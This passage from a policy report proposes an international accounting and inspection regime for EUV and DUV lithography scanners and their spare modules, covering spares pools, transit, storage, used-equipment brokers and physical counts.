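K is the limit when the pool is the builder's only source of parts. If the builder can get one set of projection optics elsewhere, there are two sets in all and K rises to 2. A second outside set adds nothing, because the pool has enough frames and wafer stages for only two scanners. If the builder can also make frames and wafer stages, and has plenty of optics, K rises to 3.

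A pool with no optics could supply every other module for two scanners, yet its K would be 0 and it would look harmless. The registrar should therefore repeat the calculation with each module left out in turn. In the example, leaving out the optics gives 2, and leaving out any other module gives 1. If leaving out a module raises K sharply, that module most needs guarding. A builder who lacks only optics is limited by the number of spare sets of optics.

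A complete kit can go uncounted if its modules are split between pools. If one warehouse has the optics and another has everything else, each has a K of 0 (no complete kits), but a lorry could bring the modules together in an afternoon. The registrar should therefore calculate K for all the pools in a country together, and then for the whole world, since modules can be moved by air. The registrar should also calculate K once for working modules only and once with repairable modules included.

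Not all modules fit together, so each model family needs its own count. A builder with a full set of matching modules would still need thousands of smaller parts, the control software, and people who could align everything to make a working scanner. K is best understood as a warning level, and a treaty could set a ceiling on it for each country.

The easiest way to keep K at 0 in most countries would be to store all the spare projection optics in one or two places, such as the Zeiss factory in Germany. A fab that needed a new set would wait a few days longer, which would be tolerable because projection optics rarely fail. Applying the same rule to collectors would be very disruptive and achieve much less.

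### One-for-one exchange

The pool's records are most likely to go wrong during a replacement, when a good module goes out and a worn one is supposed to come back. Under a proposed one-for-one exchange rule, sending out a replacement would open an exchange in the registry. The exchange would stay open until the old module was returned or verifiably destroyed.

The vendor would open the exchange by entering the numbers of the new module, the failed module and the scanner's frame. The technician would confirm both module numbers during the swap. The failed module would then go into the transit account, and the repair centre would close the exchange by recording its arrival. The fab would end up with the same number of modules as before.

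The new module would have to go out before the old one came back, because otherwise the fab would lose production while both were travelling. Some exchanges will therefore always be open. If the fleet of 300 scanners needs 300 collectors a year and old ones must come back within 30 days, no more than about 25 collector exchanges should be open on average. Any exchange still open on day 31 would automatically appear on a list.

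The rule would prevent a fab from quietly building up spares by reporting false failures, since it would have to give up a module for each one. A fab could still return an empty housing. Repair centres would catch most of these because they open and test what they receive, but the registry shouldn't count a sealed crate as a returned module until someone has looked inside. The treaty should also define "destroyed" strictly. A fab could remove the mirrors before crushing the housing, so for optics the treaty should require the destruction of the mirrors themselves.

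When a vendor opens a new warehouse or a fab adds scanners, the pool of spare modules has to grow, and no old module will come back in exchange. These additions should be registered openly as new stock, with a reason. Upgrades are riskier because the module removed may still work, so it should have to be returned on the same terms as a broken one.

US export law already has a rule of this kind, a licence exception for servicing and replacement parts known as RPL. It lets exporters send parts abroad without a licence application if each one replaces a part in equipment that was lawfully exported. The old part must be destroyed abroad or returned promptly to the supplier. Exporters can't use the exception to build up new stocks of spares abroad, but they may replace authorised spares as technicians use them.

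The American rule relies on the exporter to match the two parts, and it says "promptly" without setting a fixed deadline. A registry would set one and have an outside body do the matching. It would also have to allow stocks abroad, since fabs need common spares nearby, but each stock would have its own account. As with temporary exports, the exception does not let a vendor send the lithography equipment on the Commerce Department's list to China.

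### The F-35 spares pool

The records of the American-led F-35 fighter programme show how badly a worldwide pool of shared spares can go wrong. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the pool in *F-35 Program* (2023).

Countries that fly the F-35 pay for access to a common pool of spare parts, which the US Department of Defense owns and two main contractors, Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney, manage. The parts range from engines to bolts and are held at more than 50 sites besides the contractors' main facilities. A part becomes Australia's property when a mechanic fits it to an Australian aircraft and returns to US ownership when it is removed.

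GAO found that the Pentagon office running the programme had no complete record of its own and relied on the contractors for the number, location and cost of the parts. The office had spent about $12 million on an inventory and still couldn't produce those figures.

Much of the trouble came from a dispute, which had been going on since 2015, over which parts counted as "government-furnished property". One contractor held that a part no longer counted once the government had accepted it, unless a contract was changed to say that it did, and the regional office overseeing that contractor agreed. The programme office and the other contractor thought the parts had counted all along. Because of the dispute, the first contractor didn't report losses through the Pentagon's usual system, but kept spreadsheets and passed on reports from time to time.

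Between May 2018 and October 2022, that contractor recorded losses of more than a million parts, worth over $85 million. It had reported about 60,000 of them to the programme office, which had reviewed less than 2 percent of the total. More than 19,000 other parts were waiting for a decision on how to dispose of them, some for as long as five years, although federal rules allow 120 days.

The average lost part was worth about $85, so most were probably small items such as fasteners, which a scanner registry would leave out. "Losses" also included parts that were damaged or destroyed. But the missing items included 34 actuator doors worth more than $3.2 million, or about $94,000 each, and 14 batteries worth about $150,000 each. The programme office replied that it knew where the "vast majority" of the parts were, according to AviationPros' *Pentagon Cannot Account for Thousands of F-35 Parts,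 GAO Says*. Even if that is true, thousands of parts could still be unaccounted for. The Pentagon accepted all four of GAO's recommendations.

A scanner registry would track thousands of modules rather than millions of parts, so it should do much better. The dispute over definitions is more worrying because it could happen however few modules there are. A chipmaker may own a spare that ASML stores, or ASML may own one stored in a chipmaker's building, and each company may assume that the other is reporting it. If the registry always treats whoever controls the building as the custodian, the module will be in someone's account even while its ownership is disputed. The registrar also needs its own copy of the records and separate codes for "missing" and "destroyed".

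Slow repairs can increase the number of modules in a spares pool. Defense One's *Pentagon propping up F-35 readiness by buying new parts* (2023) describes how the programme bought new parts while thousands of broken ones waited for repair. A scanner vendor under pressure from angry customers would probably do the same. Each new module it bought would leave a broken one on the shelf, and a patient engineer might be able to build one working module from two broken ones. The registry should therefore record how long each broken module has been waiting for repair and the deadline for repairing or destroying it.

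### Scanners broken up for parts

Spares also come from old scanners. When a vendor or dealer dismantles one, the registrar can check the dismantling report against the machine's last service record. If the record lists ten numbered modules, the report must account for all ten, for example four moved to the spares pool, one installed in another scanner and five destroyed. If the early EUV models also had ten modules each, ASML's 26 retired systems would have contained about 260. The public totals don't show where those modules are now.

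One retired scanner can change a pool's K considerably. For example, adding its complete set of ten modules to the pool in the table would give the pool two sets of projection optics and raise K from 1 to 2.

The best-known allegation about salvaged parts concerns a prototype EUV machine in China. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed the machine in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

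Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that it was salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets. Intermediary companies sometimes concealed the final buyer. The prototype also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to one of these people and another source. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and copying components from both EUV and DUV machines. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who put a component back together received a bonus.

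ASML replied that it was understandable for others to try to copy its machines, but that this was very hard to do. It denied that any customer in China had ever bought an EUV system. It said it guards its trade secrets but can't control where former employees work. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it wasn't aware of such reports.

The evidence for the salvaged parts comes mostly from anonymous sources, and nobody has published a serial number. But part of the account can be checked against listings Reuters found on Alibaba's auction site, which show that older ASML lithography equipment was on sale in China as recently as October 2025. That equipment need not have been EUV, and many DUV machines are in China lawfully, so the older machines the team took apart were probably mostly DUV. The EUV components on the graduates' desks are harder to explain, and they fit the American allegation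 of June 2026 about parts better than they fit any claim about a complete scanner.

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, warns that Beijing has a record of overstating its breakthroughs in chipmaking equipment. That record counts less here because the project was secret and the government had announced nothing. In July 2026, Reuters still described the machine as years from production.

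The team struggled most with optics like those Zeiss makes, which supports guarding projection optics more closely than any other module. It also shows the limits of K. The team had built its own light source and very large frame, so a pool with a K of 0 could still have contained the optics the team lacked. ASML's optics might not have fitted such a different machine, but they would have been valuable to study.

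ASML's argument that customers can't move a scanner without its help is also weaker when a buyer wants only the parts. Reinstalling a scanner takes expert alignment, but this buyer doesn't need the scanner to work again.

Second-hand sales would therefore need their own rules. A bank that takes over a bankrupt chipmaker's equipment would become its custodian and would have to register as such before auctioning it. The listing should include the frame number, and the buyer should have to open an account before collecting the machine. A dealer who breaks up a scanner would file the same dismantling report as the vendor. The rules would have to cover Nikon and Canon as well as ASML, or buyers would go to the makers the registry left out.

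### Controls on servicing

Some American policymakers also want to restrict parts and repairs for scanners that China already has. The main proposal is the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to align their rules on sales and servicing in China with Washington's, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

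The bill would affect every kind of support for a scanner. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) lists repairs, software updates and training, and *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026) adds spare parts for machines already delivered.

The case for such controls is that China's scanners depend on outside help. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute argue that banning sales achieves little if China's existing DUV machines can run indefinitely. They say the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. CNAS predicts that without this maintenance the fleet would deteriorate significantly within a year. Chiu says foreign servicing is also helping China develop its own immersion scanners, and argues that the US could respond under existing rules.

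The one-year prediction is less certain than it sounds. CNAS attributes the six-month interval to a single expert and says only ASML can do the work. Fedasiuk and Torres say ASML "often" does it, which suggests that others sometimes can. Chinese engineers would also learn to do it quickly if they had no choice, and they could take parts from the weakest machines.

Opponents make several arguments. Stanciuc reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. The Dutch foreign ministry objects to American law reaching beyond American borders, calling this "unacceptable between partners". Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales could be at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Supporters of the controls also accept that China would probably retaliate.

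CNAS answers Dassen's argument by noting that China has been trying to build its own chip industry for over a decade and will continue whatever Washington does. A servicing ban would also force China to divide its few lithography engineers between repairing old machines and designing new ones. The reply is reasonable as far as China's intentions go, but a ban could still affect how much money and talent the effort attracts. China is already making progress under the current restrictions. Reuters reported in July 2026 that production of home-grown immersion scanners had begun.

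Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for including a group of chip export measures in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the MATCH Act is one of the three bills in the group. Negotiators had softened the section on servicing. The earlier version would have stopped ASML and other vendors from maintaining restricted machines in China at all, whereas the new one would let them do it with Washington's permission. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

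The difference between a ban and a permission requirement matters a great deal for a registry, because a ban would stop both the visits by a vendor's engineers and the one-for-one exchange of modules. The engineers are the people best placed to read the numbers on a scanner's modules, and the exchange works only if they bring new modules and take the old ones away. Under a ban, a fab with 20 scanners might break up one to keep the other 19 running, and its modules would move from machine to machine with no outside record. Second-hand parts would also become more valuable, which would attract the kind of intermediaries that Reuters described.

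A permission requirement could have the opposite effect if each application listed the scanner, the module going in and the module coming out. The US government would then hold something close to a service register for part of China's fleet. China would have little reason to trust a register held by the US, so a treaty would need to have an international body keep it. The treaty would also need to guarantee that fabs that reported honestly could still get their machines repaired.

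## Accounting for tools in transit and in storage

A complete High NA scanner ships in more than 250 crates, while a worn collector can go back to the repair centre in one or two. The scanner's crates spend several weeks on lorries, in aircraft and in airport warehouses, where the people moving them can't tell a crate of projection optics from any other heavy crate.

### How a scanner travels

Bits&Chips reports that logistics takes up much of ASML's engineers' attention when they start designing a new machine. This should help a registry, because the scanner separates at points its designers chose, and most of the numbered modules probably travel whole.

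After the factory test, technicians partly dismantle the scanner, pack it and send it to an airport by lorry. The published figures vary with the machine and the journey:

| Scanner and journey | Packing | Aircraft | Lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV, ordinary delivery | About 40 containers | 3 | 20 |
| Standard EUV, Oregon to Ireland | No figure | 4 | More than 35 |
| High NA EXE:5000, Veldhoven to Oregon | More than 250 crates in 43 containers | Several | 20 |

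The figures for an ordinary delivery come from Semiconductor Digest. Reuters' *The $250 million ASML ‘printer’ behind Nvidia’s chips* (2026) also reports about 40 containers, and the freight company DHL reports the same numbers of aircraft and lorries.

Evertiq's *An ASML EUV system arrives at Intel's fab in Ireland* describes the arrival of a scanner that Intel already had at its development site in Oregon. Because Intel moved this scanner rather than buying a new one, ASML's sales figures would not show the move, and a list of operating scanners could look the same before and after it.

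Intel's figures for the High NA scanner put the shipment at 43 freight containers. The Star's *ASML ships first "High NA" lithography system to Intel* (2023) described the load that left Veldhoven as 250 crates "including 13 large containers". Both descriptions may be right, since a large crate is not a freight container. But a customs officer who expects 13 containers and counts 43 will stop the lorries. A registry would need one unit for counting, and the best choice is probably the smallest package that someone can seal and move on its own.

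Only the "first modules" of the scanner left ASML in December 2023, according to Middleton (2024) in *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*, an article for ASML. Data Center Dynamics reported that ASML shipped the machine on 21 December and that Intel announced its arrival on 4 January. The 14 days between these dates therefore apply to one load, not the whole scanner.

Rebuilding takes much longer. ASML doesn't seem to publish an installation time for a standard EUV scanner, though SMIC planned on about six months for the one it never received. *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research* (Hess, 2026) reported on 22 July that parts of Albany's High NA scanner had arrived, and engineers ran the first wafers at the end of November, which gives a rough figure of a little over four months. imec received its scanner in March and expected qualification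 to last until at least October.

### How many scanners are in crates

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025. If each spends 14 days in transit, an average of 48 × 14/365, or about 1.8, are in transit at any time. If a scanner's last load leaves four weeks after its first, some part of the scanner is in transit for six weeks, and the average rises to about 5.5. So on an average day, about two to six new EUV scanners are wholly or partly in transit from the factory to a fab, in addition to the 24 or so being installed.

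Sales only approximate dispatches. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML had shipped its first EXE:5200B by July 2025 and was still installing it, almost certainly at Intel. The estimate also omits scanners that chipmakers move between their own fabs, as Intel did, and nobody publishes a count of those.

The numbers will probably grow, because ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. At 62 scanners a year, the same calculation gives between 2.4 and 7.1.

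A switch from air to sea freight would matter more. In June 2024, the port operator APM Terminals handled a trial shipment of a mask stage by sea, which it described as a step in ASML's transition away from air freight. If a sea journey took eight weeks, including time in port, about 7 EUV scanners would be in transit at any one time, even at the 2025 rate. These shipments could not meet the 30-day limit that START set for missiles in transit, so the registry would need a longer limit for sea freight.

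More DUV scanners are in transit. ASML sold 225 in 2025, including 131 immersion machines. If each took two weeks to ship, about 9 would be in transit on an average day, not counting those from Nikon and Canon or used machines sold by others.

### Who answers for a scanner on the way

A registry could hold the shipper responsible until the receiver confirms that the scanner has arrived, or hold the receiver responsible from the moment of dispatch. It could also put the scanner in a separate transit account. Suppose the imaginary vendor has 22 scanners in its factory and sends one to a fab that has 10. While the scanner is in the air, inspectors at the two sites would find the following:

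| Rule | Factory: on the books / on the floor | Transit account | Fab: on the books / on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipper answers until receipt | 22 / 21 | None | 10 / 10 |
| Receiver answers from dispatch | 21 / 21 | None | 11 / 10 |
| Separate transit account | 21 / 21 | 1 | 10 / 10 |

Holding the shipper responsible gives the vendor a reason to press the receiver for confirmation. But the factory's count would be wrong whenever a scanner was in transit, which for a large vendor is nearly always. Inspectors would get used to a difference of one or two and could miss a real loss.

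Holding the receiver responsible from dispatch is worse, because the fab would answer for a machine it had never seen and the vendor would no longer have to account for it. A vendor could also clear a scanner from its books by falsely recording its dispatch to a friendly fab that was slow to report that it hadn't arrived.

With a transit account, both sites' records balance, and every scanner in transit is on one list with the date it left. Each entry still needs a custodian who can answer questions about the scanner.

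The two working systems closest to this problem both keep someone responsible at all times. Under paragraph 91 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for most safeguards agreements, an exporting state is responsible for nuclear material until the importing state takes over. The two states agree on the point of transfer, which can be no later than the material's arrival at its destination. A state doesn't become responsible just because the material crosses its territory or travels in its aircraft.

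The European Union's customs transit procedure lets companies move goods between customs offices before anyone has paid duty on them. Under Article 233 of the Union Customs Code, the "holder of the procedure" must present the goods intact and on time at the office of destination. A carrier or recipient who accepts the goods knowing that they are in transit must do the same.

The best arrangement for scanners is probably a transit account in which the shipper is the custodian of each entry until the crates enter the receiver's site. The carrier would also be responsible for the seals on any crate it was carrying. The vendor would still have a reason to follow up with the receiver, and the factory's count would still be correct.

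### One shipment from notice to closing

The table below shows how a registry could record the journey of an imaginary standard EUV scanner from a Dutch factory to a fab in Taiwan. The scanner has ten numbered modules and travels in three aircraft.

| Day | What happens | What the registry records |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | The vendor gives notice | Frame number, destination, route, packing dates and expected arrival |
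| 0 | Technicians pack the scanner, and an inspector or the customer's engineer checks the module numbers and seals the crates | The crate manifest, with the number of every seal and sensor |
| 1 | The first lorries leave | The scanner out of the factory account and into transit, due by day 30 |
| 3 | The first aircraft leaves the EU | The border crossing and the seals on board |
| 5 | The main frame and three other modules reach the fab | The scanner out of transit and into the fab's account as "installing", with 4 of 10 modules received |
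| 8 | Fab staff check the seals and the sensor logs | A result for each crate |
| 12 and 19 | The other two loads arrive | 8 of 10 modules received, then all 10 |
| 22 | Fab staff check the last seals | Shipment received |
| About 150 | Technicians mount the last numbered module | All ten numbers as read from the machine, and the shipment closed |

The two weeks' notice comes from nuclear safeguards. A state planning to export more than a small amount of nuclear material must normally tell the IAEA at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The agency can then come to identify and seal the material, but it must not delay the shipment. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission passes this duty on to companies, which must notify it in writing under its rule *§ 75.43 Circumstances requiring advance notification*. A treaty on scanners would have to place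 a similar duty on vendors, since they, not the government, know the packing dates.

The manifest would link each crate to its scanner by listing the crate's number and weight, the scanner's frame number and any numbered module inside. At 250 crates each, 48 scanners a year would fill 12,000 crates, far too many to seal and check individually. But each scanner's ten numbered modules should fit in perhaps a dozen crates, or fewer than 600 crates a year for all 48 scanners. The crates of cables and panels could travel without a registry seal.

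**Seals** need stricter rules in a registry than in EU customs law. Under the detailed transit rules, also headed *Title VII Special Procedures*, customs officers seal the container or the individual packages and record each seal's number. Tampering with a seal must leave traces visible to the naked eye. But by default the rules exempt air freight if each consignment has a label with its air waybill number. EUV scanners nearly always travel by air, so a registry that copied this exemption would leave them unsealed, and the label can't show whether anyone has opened the crate.

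**Sensors** also serve the vendor's interests, because vibration, shock, humidity, and changes in temperature and pressure can harm chipmaking equipment, according to Semiconductor Digest. VRR (2022), a container maker, built three special containers for ASML, including one more than seven metres long and a smaller one that heats or cools the others. They hold their temperature even if it is −25°C or 45°C outside. If the temperature inside one of them jumped overnight in an airport warehouse, somebody may have opened it, even if the seal looked intact. The registrar should receive the readings directly from the sensors, because a vendor could edit its own copy.

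These containers may also be the sort of transport equipment that American officials said had reached China. There can't be many of them, so numbering each one would cost little. If one arrived somewhere with no registered shipment, that would be reason to call and ask about it.

The EU rules require customs officers at the border to record the passage of the goods and report it to the office of departure. (These rules are a model here, not a description of what ASML does, because a new scanner leaving Veldhoven would normally go through export formalities instead of the transit procedure.) When the goods arrive, the office of destination must notify the office of departure the same day, and it normally has three more days to send the results of its checks. The arrival notice alone doesn't count as proof that the transit ended properly. This distinction is worth copying, because someone can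 confirm that 250 crates have arrived without knowing what is in them.

One proposed rule would register a new scanner when its projection optics are first mounted on the main frame. If that first happened in the customer's fab, the whole shipment would count as loose modules. This may occur with High NA machines. According to a report reposted on SemiWiki, an industry forum, Christophe Fouquet said that ASML had found a way to install parts of these machines directly at the customer's factory, without first assembling them and taking them apart again. A forum repost is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible because it would save months. The treaty should therefore register the scanner when the vendor dispatches a frame and optics to the same destination, if the optics have not yet been mounted.

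### Split loads, damage and diversions

EU transit law requires a separate declaration for each aircraft, even though one declaration can list up to 1,999 items, according to *Common/Union Transit*, a set of British guidance. A scanner shipped in three aircraft would therefore have three declarations, each with its own deadline, and the rules don't require them to be linked. If the third aircraft carried the optics and its load disappeared, the files for the other two would still be in order.

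The manifest would link the modules to their scanner. The scanner's entry would move between accounts with the main frame, and each of the other numbered modules would have its own line. In this case, the fab's account would show a scanner with eight of its ten modules, and the transit account would show two overdue modules, one of them the projection optics.

Someone could also split a shipment on purpose, by sending a whole scanner to one country as what look like ten unrelated spare parts. To address this, the safeguards rules require a state to give notice of small shipments too, if those sent to one country within three months add up to more than the limit. A registry could do the same with modules, by adding up all those sent to a country in three months and calculating how many complete scanners they would make.

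Suppose a forklift driver drops a crate containing a wafer stage, and a shock sensor records the drop. The fab opens the crate in front of a witness, records the stage as damaged and sends it back. The vendor sends another from its pool. The registry would treat this as an ordinary one-for-one exchange. The manifest would keep the old stage's number with a note of the new one, so the total would stay at ten. If a fab invented the damage, the sensor log would show no shock.

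Diversions need a different rule. If a typhoon closes the airport in Taipei and the aircraft lands in Seoul, no South Korean company should have to open an account. The carrier would report the landing, and the registry would add a note to the transit entry. If workers unload the crates or move them to another aircraft, somebody should check the seals before the crates leave again. Similarly, the EU rules already require a carrier who has to break a seal or leave a prescribed route to present the goods to the nearest customs authority, which decides whether the journey can continue.

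The EU rules also let a transit end at a different customs office from the one declared. This can save ordinary goods a journey, but a scanner licensed for Taiwan shouldn't be delivered to another country because bad weather diverted the shipment. A registry should allow a new destination only if the original exporting government has approved it.

### Matching the two reports

In nuclear accounting, the shipper and the receiver each report a shipment, identifying the batch, the date and, where appropriate, the areas that the material left and entered. The receiver measures the material instead of copying the shipper's figure. Any gap between the two figures is a "shipper/receiver difference", which has its own line in the accounts.

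For scanners the two sides would compare lists of numbers, so most differences would be easy to describe:

| What the registrar finds | Possible innocent cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatch, but no arrival by the due date | A missed flight or a late form | Call the shipper and the carrier that day |
| An arrival, but no dispatch | The shipper forgot to file | Inspect before anyone unpacks, and check whether the scanner was ever registered |
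| A module number that differs | A typing error, or two similar modules in the wrong crates | Read the number on the module |
| A seal number that differs | A customs officer opened the crate and resealed it | Ask for the officer's record |
| Dates that differ | One side used the landing and the other the arrival at the fab | Correct the entry |

An arrival without a dispatch is the most serious of these, because the scanner may have been missing from the registry since the first list. A dispatch without an arrival usually means that something is late.

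The nuclear reporting timetable is much too slow for a lithography registry to copy. States must report a change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Under that rule, a scanner's dispatch on 1 March might not be reported until 30 April, when the scanner could already have been at the fab for six weeks. There are so few shipments that the sender and recipient could both file the same day.

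Matching also fails if only one side belongs to the system. If nuclear material goes to a state where the IAEA will not safeguard it, the exporter must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the agency within three months of the handover. Governments have also filled gaps voluntarily. In 1974 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States offered to report their exports and imports of nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*. A country that refused to join a scanner treaty might still agree to confirm what it received, which would be a much smaller commitment than joining.

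### When a scanner does not arrive

EU customs offices follow a fixed timetable when goods go missing. The office of departure sets the deadline for arrival at the start, taking account of the route and the type of transport, and no other authority along the way can change it. If the deadline passes without an arrival notice, the longest version of the enquiry goes like this:

| Step | Latest day after the deadline |
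|---|---|
| Customs asks the office of destination for information | 7 |
| Customs asks the holder of the procedure | 42 |
| The holder replies | 70 |
| A customs office answers any further questions | 110 |

Customs decides who owes the duty only after that. Officials can start sooner if they suspect something is wrong, but 110 days is nearly as long as it took to get from the first parts to the first wafers in Albany. A thief with expert help could rebuild most of a scanner before the enquiry ended.

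These time limits suit a system that handles huge numbers of ordinary loads. A scanner registry would handle about one EUV dispatch a week, so an official could telephone the carrier on the first day and expect a photograph of the seals by the third. The safeguards rules are closer to what is needed, because they require a state to send a special report without delay if unusual circumstances, including a significant delay in transit, suggest that material may be lost.

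Under the EU system, the holder also provides a financial guarantee to cover any duty that may fall due. *NCTS Phase 5* (2024), from the British tax and customs authority HMRC, warns traders that HMRC may hold some or all of this money until an enquiry is over. Such a guarantee would achieve very little for a scanner, because duty on chipmaking equipment is often low or zero, and a government that wanted an EUV scanner badly enough would accept losing a deposit of several times the scanner's price.

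The registrar could impose a stronger sanction by refusing to approve further shipments to a receiver until the receiver accounts for the missing scanner. ASML's customers are eager to secure orders for 2030 because they expect demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026). A chipmaker waiting for machines has far more to lose from a suspended delivery than from a fine. Suspension wouldn't deter a shell company that meant to buy only one machine, so the registrar should check new receivers before the first shipment.

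### A year in storage

A scanner may not go into service when it reaches its intended site. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* reports that a scanner for Elon Musk's planned chip plant could sit idle for some time while builders complete the facility. Chipmakers have good reason to accept a machine early, since they may wait years for another delivery slot.

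Scanners stored until their fabs are ready could easily become the largest group of EUV scanners in crates. If one in ten of the 48 sold each year waited a year, about 5 would be in storage on an average day, more than twice the number in transit if each shipment takes 14 days. The owner of a stored scanner may not look at it for months.

The time limit on transit prevents anyone from reporting a tool in long-term storage as still in transit. On day 30, the imaginary scanner would have to enter either the fab's account or a storage account in the name of whoever controlled the warehouse. The entry would give a date by which the owner expected to install the machine. If the owner missed that date, it would have to set a new one and explain the delay.

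Seals also tend to be broken in storage for innocent reasons. ASML asks customers to return packaging and other transport materials for reuse, and it will want special containers back for the next delivery, so warehouse staff may have to repack the modules. Under the EU rules for customs inspections, an officer who removes a seal should fit one at least as good and record the new number. A registry should require the same, with a witness whenever someone opens a crate containing a numbered module.

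A fab might also borrow parts from a stored scanner. If a wafer stage fails in a working machine and the nearest spare is a week away, the manager might want to use one of the two good stages in the warehouse. The loan makes commercial sense, and the registry should allow it if the fab records both stages by number. Otherwise the stored scanner would gradually become an incomplete set of parts.

Checking the seals would not take long. Nuclear safeguards rules cap routine inspection of a sealed store at a sixth of a person's working year, or 50 days. A warehouse with one scanner and a dozen sealed crates might need four half-day visits a year.

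### Used scanners in brokers' warehouses

The maker usually knows about a new scanner in storage because it still has to install the machine, but it may know nothing about a used one. Brokers buy used scanners from chipmakers, store them until they find a buyer, and sometimes sell them to other brokers. Nearly all of these scanners use DUV or older types of light.

ASML takes part in some of this trade by reselling used systems and relocating machines for a fee, but buyers and sellers don't have to involve it. ASML accounts for installation as a separate service if the customer or another company could do the work, which suggests it thinks they could for some models. Its statement that customers can't move and reinstall a scanner without its help was about EUV, and it would be a mistake to rely on that statement for DUV.

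Even ASML may struggle to trace the oldest machines. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes a programme to keep its PAS 5500 scanners running until at least 2035, which includes recovering documents and coping with knowledge lost as engineers retire. If ASML has to recover technical documents from the 1990s, it may not have a complete list of the machines' current owners either. But these scanners make simple chips, so gaps in their records matter less.

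Export licences give only a partial record. Since November 2025 every EU country has required a licence to export immersion scanners from the EU, as the Netherlands already did. That requirement doesn't apply when a broker in Germany sells a scanner to a broker in Italy. A scanner could change hands several times inside the EU and then appear at the border with an owner unknown to the authorities.

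Warehouses could hold many tools. Nobody publishes a figure, but if brokers handled 100 used DUV scanners a year and each scanner waited nine months for a buyer, about 75 would be in storage at any time.

A registry could license brokers on terms similar to those EU customs law sets for an "authorised consignee", a trader whom customs trusts to receive goods at its own premises. The trader must report each arrival immediately, wait for permission to unload, and report what it found by the third day after receiving permission. Each licensed broker would have an account for its warehouse and would let inspectors count the machines there. A broker that only advertises a scanner for someone else would not be its custodian, so the scanner would stay in the account of the fab or warehouse where it was.

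The rule that the shipper is responsible for a tool until it arrives would have to change when the buyer of a used scanner hires the carrier, because the seller may not know where the lorry is going. In that case, the buyer should be the custodian from the moment the crates leave the building.

Used scanners often come without a reliable packing list, and some have had parts removed for use in other machines. The inspector would have to open the crates at least once, record the frame number and any numbered modules, and reseal the crates. The registry entry should list any missing parts, since a scanner can't expose wafers without its projection lens.

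Many brokers would prefer not to register, and the best way to persuade them is to make unregistered scanners hard to sell. If ASML, Nikon and Canon agreed to supply parts and service only for registered frames, buyers would ask for the registry entry before paying. Independent repair firms and parts from scrapped machines would weaken the effect, particularly for older models. This restriction would work best for immersion scanners, which depend most on their makers and are the most important for a registry to find.

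## Checking the accounts against the physical machines

Even if every broker registered, the registry would contain only what custodians reported, and some of them would be mistaken or lying. Inspectors would have to visit and count the machines. No inspectorate has ever done this for scanners, so the procedure below is a proposal. The closest published work, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), describes how BIS or accredited auditors could check that exported chips are still where they should be.

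### Freezing and counting

The registrar would first choose a date and close the accounts for it. From midnight, no scanner or numbered module could cross a site boundary until the inspectors had finished, which might take two days. Without this freeze, an item that moved between sites during the inspection could be counted twice or not at all.

Scanners could keep printing wafers during a freeze on movements, so the disruption would be small. With 48 EUV deliveries a year, a two-day freeze would delay a delivery in about one of every four counts. Repairs would need an exception, because a large fleet uses 300 collectors a year and one or two would fail during the freeze. A technician could fit a spare already on the site, report the numbers of both collectors and keep the old one there. For crates in flight, the carrier would report which were on board, and an inspector would read their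 seals at the next airport.

Inspectors should count the items at every site at the same time, so that no custodian can show them the same item twice. This hardly matters for an installed EUV scanner, since nobody can take one apart and rebuild it somewhere else in a few days. But a custodian could move a crated scanner or a spare wafer stage from one warehouse to another overnight.

Counting everywhere at once takes a lot of people. ASML alone has more than 60 locations, so sending two inspectors to each would take more than 120 people, and imec, brokers and Nikon would need inspectors too. A version that needs fewer inspectors would have every custodian file a complete list of numbers and locations by noon on the first day. The registrar would then announce which sites the inspectors would visit. A custodian with a gap to hide would have to file a false list before knowing whether anyone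 would check it. The registrar could also compare the lists straight away for numbers that appear on more than one.

### Matching the numbers

The inspectors should bring the registrar's list rather than rely on the custodian's. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector needs a record of which chips should be at a site to confirm that they are there. BIS mostly lacks such records. Its export filings show cumulative shipments rather than what a site holds today, and its general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. (Data centres with a special BIS authorisation must keep them and report twice a year.) A registry would have the book inventory for each account, so its inspectors would start with the kind of record that BIS mostly lacks.

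Inspectors would match scanners by frame number, because an upgrade may have changed the model name. ASML carried out a significant number of upgrades on EUV scanners at customers' sites in 2025, and an inspector checking for the model named on the original delivery note could easily conclude that the wrong machine was there.

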